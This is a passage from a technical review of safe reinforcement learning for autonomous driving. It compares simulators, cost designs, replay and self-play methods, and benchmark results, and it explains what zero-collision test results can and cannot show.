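CARLA, the simulator in the RECPO experiment, renders photorealistic streets. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) point out that this makes it slower than simulators that represent traffic only as objects on a map. Many learning methods don't use the images. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, the agent reads the exact position, speed and heading of its car and up to four neighbours from the simulator. It chooses to speed up, hold its speed, slow down or change lane, and CARLA's controller steers and brakes.

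Standard CARLA tests use routes of 1 to 3 km. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the traffic as rule-based vehicles that react to the car being tested and can change lanes. The car's approach also triggers scripted events, such as a pedestrian running into the road.

MetaDrive is a lighter simulator that builds random maps from pieces such as curves, ramps, roundabouts and intersections. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical set-up. The car receives 49 numbers as input: 30 laser distances of up to 50 m, 9 values for its own motion and place on the road, and 10 for the route ahead. It controls its steering and acceleration. Each lane has 12 other vehicles per kilometre, moving at an average of 30 km/h. The cost is 1 for hitting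 something or leaving the lane, and 0 otherwise.

This cost ignores near misses. A designer can add a cost that rises as the gap shrinks, as Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving*, do for their method DSAC-H:

cost = 5 × [1 − tanh(x / 0.5v)]

Here x is the distance to the vehicle ahead in metres and v is the car's speed in metres per second. At 20 m/s, the cost per step is 0.2 at a distance of 20 m, 1.2 at 10 m and 2.7 at 5 m. The cost critic therefore receives nonzero costs long before a crash. However, because all costs are added into a single sum, close following can outweigh a crash. The collision penalty of 100 equals the cost of only about 84 steps at a distance of 10 m.

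### What the scores measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of drives that reach the destination |
| Collision rate | Share of drives with at least one collision |
| Route completion | Average share of the route that the car covers |
| Driving score (CARLA) | Route completion multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each infraction |
| Distance between incidents | Total distance divided by the number of collisions and road departures |
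| Comfort | How often, or by how much, acceleration, jerk or turning rate exceeds a set level |

A car can have a 100% success rate and still have collisions. Hu and colleagues tested four methods in 50 drives each through a sharp left turn in MetaDrive. PPO, trained without a cost limit, reached the destination every time but had an average cost of 3.7 per drive. Exact Penalty Optimization (EPO), which has a cost limit, had an average cost of 0.58 but finished 52% of its drives. It often left the lane to avoid other vehicles, which ends the drive and adds a cost of 1. If all 24 failed drives ended this way, they account for 0.48 of EPO's average cost.

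A low average cost can also hide a rare crash. On an entry ramp, Hu and colleagues' method reached the destination in all 50 drives with an average cost of 0.02. That amounts to one unsafe step in total, which could have been a collision.

The driving score combines different kinds of failure into one number. Sisask and colleagues trained two networks that scored 30 and 29 out of 100 on the same CARLA routes. The first covered 56% of the route on average and the second 84%. The second hit other vehicles at an eighth of the first's rate but ran red lights almost twice as often.

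### Parallel learners and replay buffers

Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization, a driving method from 2020, speeds up CPO without a replay buffer. Several learners drive at the same time and explore different situations, and the algorithm combines their fresh data. Eight learners can collect 100,000 steps in the time one needs for 12,500. Unlike replay, parallel learning doesn't reduce the number of steps or the accidents that come with them.

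Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SafeRL-Kit*, compared five replay methods on MetaDrive, with twice the simulator's original traffic density. All five build on TD3, an off-policy method similar to SAC:

- Safety Layer predicts the next step's cost with a linear model and moves an unsafe action to the nearest one it predicts to be safe.
- Recovery RL hands control to a second, cautious policy when the predicted risk is too high. Its buffer stores both the action that the main policy proposed and the action the car took, so that the main policy learns not to repeat unsafe proposals.
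- TD3-Lagrangian uses one adjustable multiplier.
- Feasible Actor-Critic trains a network to give each state its own multiplier.
- EPO replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty of 5 on any predicted cost above the limit.

Hu and colleagues later compared their own method, LSTC, with these five methods and three on-policy ones. LSTC trains with PPO and has two constraints. The long-term constraint limits expected cost, as in any CMDP. For the short-term constraint, a separate network estimates whether the next five steps stay clear of danger, and a second multiplier penalises the policy if they don't. The table combines the results.

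| Method | Replay | Training steps | Success rate | Average cost per drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Layer | Yes | 1 million | 73% | 12.9 |
| Recovery RL | Yes | 1 million | 78% | 14.2 |
| TD3-Lagrangian | Yes | 1 million | 74% | 9.2 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | Yes | 1 million | 68% | 3.3 |
| EPO | Yes | 1 million | 73% | 4.3 |
| PPO, no cost limit | No | 10 million | 71% | 15.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | No | 10 million | 63% | 2.6 |
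| TRPO-Lagrangian | No | 10 million | 27% | 1.6 |
| LSTC | No | 10 million | 91% | 1.3 |

The replay methods reached similar or higher success rates than PPO-Lagrangian with a tenth of the data, but their costs were higher. SafeRL-Kit's goal was driving without any unsafe steps, and none of the five methods came close.

LSTC did best on both measures, but the comparison was not controlled. The figures for the five replay methods are almost identical to those in the *SafeRL-Kit* paper, so Hu and colleagues probably copied them instead of rerunning the methods. The difference in training length matters less than it seems, because LSTC's reward levelled off after about 1.5 million steps.

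The LSTC paper also has problems. As printed, the loss for the short-term network is zero if the network always outputs zero, so the network can minimise the loss without distinguishing safe drives from dangerous ones. In the results by road type, PPO-Lagrangian has the same average cost, 1.82, on three of the four types, which looks like a copying error.

A 2023 follow-up to SafeRL-Kit, *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, adds a correction step to EPO to form Unrolling Safety Layer (USL). Before the car acts, the algorithm makes up to 20 small adjustments to the proposed action, stopping once the predicted cost is below 0.1. At a discount factor of 0.99, this limit rules out an action certain to cause an unsafe step within about 229 time steps, but it still permits a 10% chance of an unsafe step immediately.

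On a speed-limit task, the correction cut the share of unsafe steps from 5.1% to 0.6%. In the driving test, USL was unsafe in 0.85% of steps and Feasible Actor-Critic in 0.66%. Dividing the average costs from 2022 by the cost rates from 2023 gives about 500 steps per drive for every method, and USL's figures match those of EPO. The follow-up therefore seems to reuse the earlier driving runs. If so, its driving results do not show what the correction adds.

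### Replay in multi-lane traffic

DSAC-H has a replay buffer and two critics that learn the distributions of future reward and future cost. It also addresses the conflict between the reward and safety gradients. Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradient is (3, 0) for improving reward and (−2, 1) for improving safety. Their sum is (1, 1). To a first approximation, a step in that direction improves reward by 3 but worsens safety by 1. DSAC-H searches near the sum for the direction that maximises the smaller of the two improvements. With the published settings, it would choose about (0.43, 2.14), which improves both by about 1.28.

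The buffer separates collisions, braking, leaving the permitted area and normal driving, and the algorithm samples more from the types for which the reward critic's prediction error is large. It doesn't use the cost critic's error, so if the reward critic already predicts a kind of collision well, the cost critic may be trained on too few examples of it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the trained car in 50 new scenarios totalling 600 km, and it had no collisions. The car could brake at no more than 1.5 m/s², so it would need 133 m to stop from 20 m/s. None of the scenarios can have required an emergency stop, and the researchers leave aggressive drivers and near-collisions to future work. Their training curves compare DSAC-H only with the version without the new gradient rule. DSAC-H had fewer collisions and reached its destination more often.

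The unified highway framework of June 2026 filters actions instead of limiting expected cost. It trains up to 11 Q-networks, each with its own replay buffer. The first network can choose any action, and the others have one or two actions removed. If the first network's choice would break a safe-distance rule, the framework switches to a network that lacks that action, and repeats this until a choice passes.

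The table shows the share of test drives without a collision. The second column gives results for a replay method with a Lagrange multiplier, and the third for a simpler filter that picks the best-rated action allowed by the rule. In the adversarial version, cars in the next lane sometimes cut in when the learning car comes close.

| Scenario | Lagrange multiplier | Simple filter | Unified framework |
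|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 96.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Merging | 57.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Leaving the highway | 40.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Two lanes, adversarial | 37.9% | 38.0% | 92.9% |

In normal traffic, almost all the benefit came from having a filter. This is evidence for hard rules over a multiplier, but not for replay, because all three methods learn with Q-networks. The adversarial result is harder to interpret because the framework had no collisions during training but had them in 7.1% of test drives, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

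### Constraints on a language-model planner

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) applies cost limits to a large vision-language model that plans a car's path. The method, Constrained GRPO, has no critic or replay buffer. The model proposes a group of paths for each recorded traffic scene, and the algorithm compares each path with the group's average. Because the current model always generates the paths, the data need no correction for an earlier policy, even though the scenes are recorded.

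The method scales the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers. Suppose the standard deviation within a group is 0.3 for progress scores and 0.1 for violations, and both have a weight of 0.5. Separate scaling gives progress and safety equal influence, whereas progress would count three times as much if the algorithm combined them first and scaled the total.

The table shows results on the harder scenes of NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark built from real driving data. The target was 99% for each safety measure.

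| Planner | No at-fault collision | Stays on the road | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 83.6 | 65.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| Constrained GRPO | 95.7% | 92.8% | 79.6 | 77.4 |

Neither constrained method met both targets. In a second set of synthetic scenes, which test whether the planner can correct its mistakes, the collision-free share fell to 85.3% for Constrained GRPO and 89.5% for PPO-Lagrangian. Using the benchmark's score as the reward worked worse than using limits. A single violation reduces that score to zero, so the model can't learn which of two unsafe paths is better.

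### Self-play without a replay buffer

The strongest evidence against the need for replay comes from GIGAFLOW, a simulator and training method by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues. It uses self-play, in which one policy controls every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian and learns from all of them. A training run covers 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in less than ten days on eight graphics processors. It costs under $5 per million kilometres, or less than $8,000 in total.

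GIGAFLOW trains with PPO on fresh data, but it uses an idea from prioritised replay. Most steps in ordinary traffic contribute very little to learning, so the algorithm drops up to 80% of steps and keeps those whose advantage is furthest from zero.

GIGAFLOW has no cost limit either. Its reward subtracts penalties for collisions, running red lights and other faults. The penalty weights vary at random between agents, and the policy receives them as an input. A designer still can't set a crash rate directly, but can try many weights on one trained policy instead of retraining for each.

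The policy beat the best earlier planners on CARLA and on two benchmarks based on recorded traffic, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on any of them. In December 2026, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues released an open-source version that can run the same training recipe on one graphics processor (*Announcing OpenGigaflow*, 2026). The table compares it with other planners. CaRL also uses reinforcement learning, while the two PDM planners follow hand-written rules.

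| Planner | nuPlan, reactive traffic | nuPlan, non-reactive traffic | CARLA longest6, version 1 | CARLA longest6, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGigaflow | 91.8 | 87.5 | 90 | 61 |
| GIGAFLOW | 93.8 | – | 92 | – |
| CaRL | 93.1 | 93.9 | – | 64 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.1 | 92.8 | – | – |
| PDM-Lite | – | – | – | 73 |

OpenGigaflow is close to the best planners on two of the four tests and further behind on the other two. Unlike CaRL and the PDM planners, it had no preparation for these benchmarks.

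Self-play may matter less than the amount of fresh data. *DriveZero* (2026) used PPO to train one policy to control a single car and another, through self-play, to control up to ten other cars as well. The two approaches had comparable average scores, although the self-play versions had twice as many updates.

### What replay is worth when simulation is cheap

GIGAFLOW processes about 1.2 million steps per second. At that rate, the 4.8 million steps RECPO needed to nearly converge would take four seconds, and a buffer of a million steps would fill in less than a second. Replay would save almost no time, as in the fast simulator CRAX.

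The self-play results show that a planner can drive well without replay. They don't show that replay makes planners worse, because none of these studies trained an off-policy method on a comparable amount of data. The results also provide little evidence about cost limits, since GIGAFLOW has none.

The trade-off changes when each step takes more time or computation. These self-play planners receive lists of nearby objects and road edges, which take little computation to produce. A policy that learns from camera images needs a simulator that renders them, and a policy that must handle skids or worn brakes needs detailed physics. A real car can collect experience only in real time. In 2019, the company Wayve used a full-size car's on-board computers to train it to follow a lane along 250 m of road. According to Hu and colleagues, the algorithm was DDPG, which has a replay buffer.

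An engineer could also train the policy on fresh data in a fast simulator, then fine-tune it with replay on the real car. The second stage would start with a competent policy and need far fewer steps. But the replay buffer would hold little data at first, and the cost critic would have to learn about real accidents from very few examples.

### What a zero-collision result means

If a car finishes n independent test drives without a crash, the highest crash rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. This is about 3/n, or about 3% for 100 drives. The table shows the same calculation for three of the studies.

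| Test | Drives | Total distance | Highest crash rate per drive | Highest crash rate per distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSAC-H | 50 | 600 km | 5.8% | one per 200 km |
| Unified framework, normal multi-lane traffic | 1,000 | at most 294 km | 0.3% | one per 98 km |
| GIGAFLOW on nuPlan, avoidable crashes only | 1,118 | under 112 km | 0.3% | one per 37 km |

The unified framework looks much safer than DSAC-H per drive, but the evidence for its safety per kilometre is weaker because its drives last at most 40 seconds. Short drives also leave out problems that build up over time, such as a missed exit or a traffic jam that the car helped to cause.

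GIGAFLOW had 15 collisions in the nuPlan test, and the researchers judged all of them unavoidable. On Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. They attribute 56% of these to the scripted traffic, which sometimes swerved into the car, and 42% to scenarios that began with a collision. Only five were avoidable mistakes by the policy. Scripted traffic can therefore make a planner look worse than it is. The unified framework's multi-lane results suggest that it can also make a planner look better, because the framework's collision rate rose from zero to 13.4% when other cars began to cut in.

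The cars in that framework's tests were also slow for a highway. The other cars started at 5 to 6 m/s, and the learning car could not exceed 10 m/s (36 km/h). With its maximum braking of 6 m/s², it can stop from that speed in about 8 m. From 30 m/s it would need 75 m, but it can observe only 50 m ahead. The tests also used exact positions, which make the safe-distance rule look more reliable. With real sensors, an error of a few metres could let an unsafe action through. GIGAFLOW's tests provide some evidence about imperfect observations, because nuPlan and Waymax contain hidden objects and missing traffic-light states from real recordings.

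A policy can fail even when it is moved from one simulator to another. Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW using a map of Tartu, Estonia, and trained their larger network on about 57 years of simulated driving. That network scored 23 on CARLA's longest routes, compared with GIGAFLOW's 92. Their first policies made no useful progress in CARLA because steering and acceleration responded differently there than in the training simulator. They fixed this by randomly varying both responses during training.

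They also examined 110 red-light violations. About 84% came from a difference in definitions, since CARLA penalises a car that has crossed the stop line but not fully entered the intersection when the light changes. In the other 16%, the car had learned to drive around the stop line through the oncoming lane. Their training simulator assigned no cost to this, so a cost limit wouldn't have prevented it.

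Real traffic includes people, who may not behave like copies of the policy. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies can diverge from human driving and fail to coordinate with people. It uses a reference policy trained on human driving to reward the learner for human-like behaviour. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises GIGAFLOW for training only on synthetic maps and with vehicles that all move in similar ways.

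Charraut and colleagues note that their agents drive about 680,000 km between infractions, but only among copies of themselves on the maps where they trained. Showing with 95% confidence that a car crashes less than once per million kilometres would take about 3 million km of driving without a crash. GIGAFLOW can simulate that distance in 25 minutes, but the result would apply only to the traffic in the simulator.
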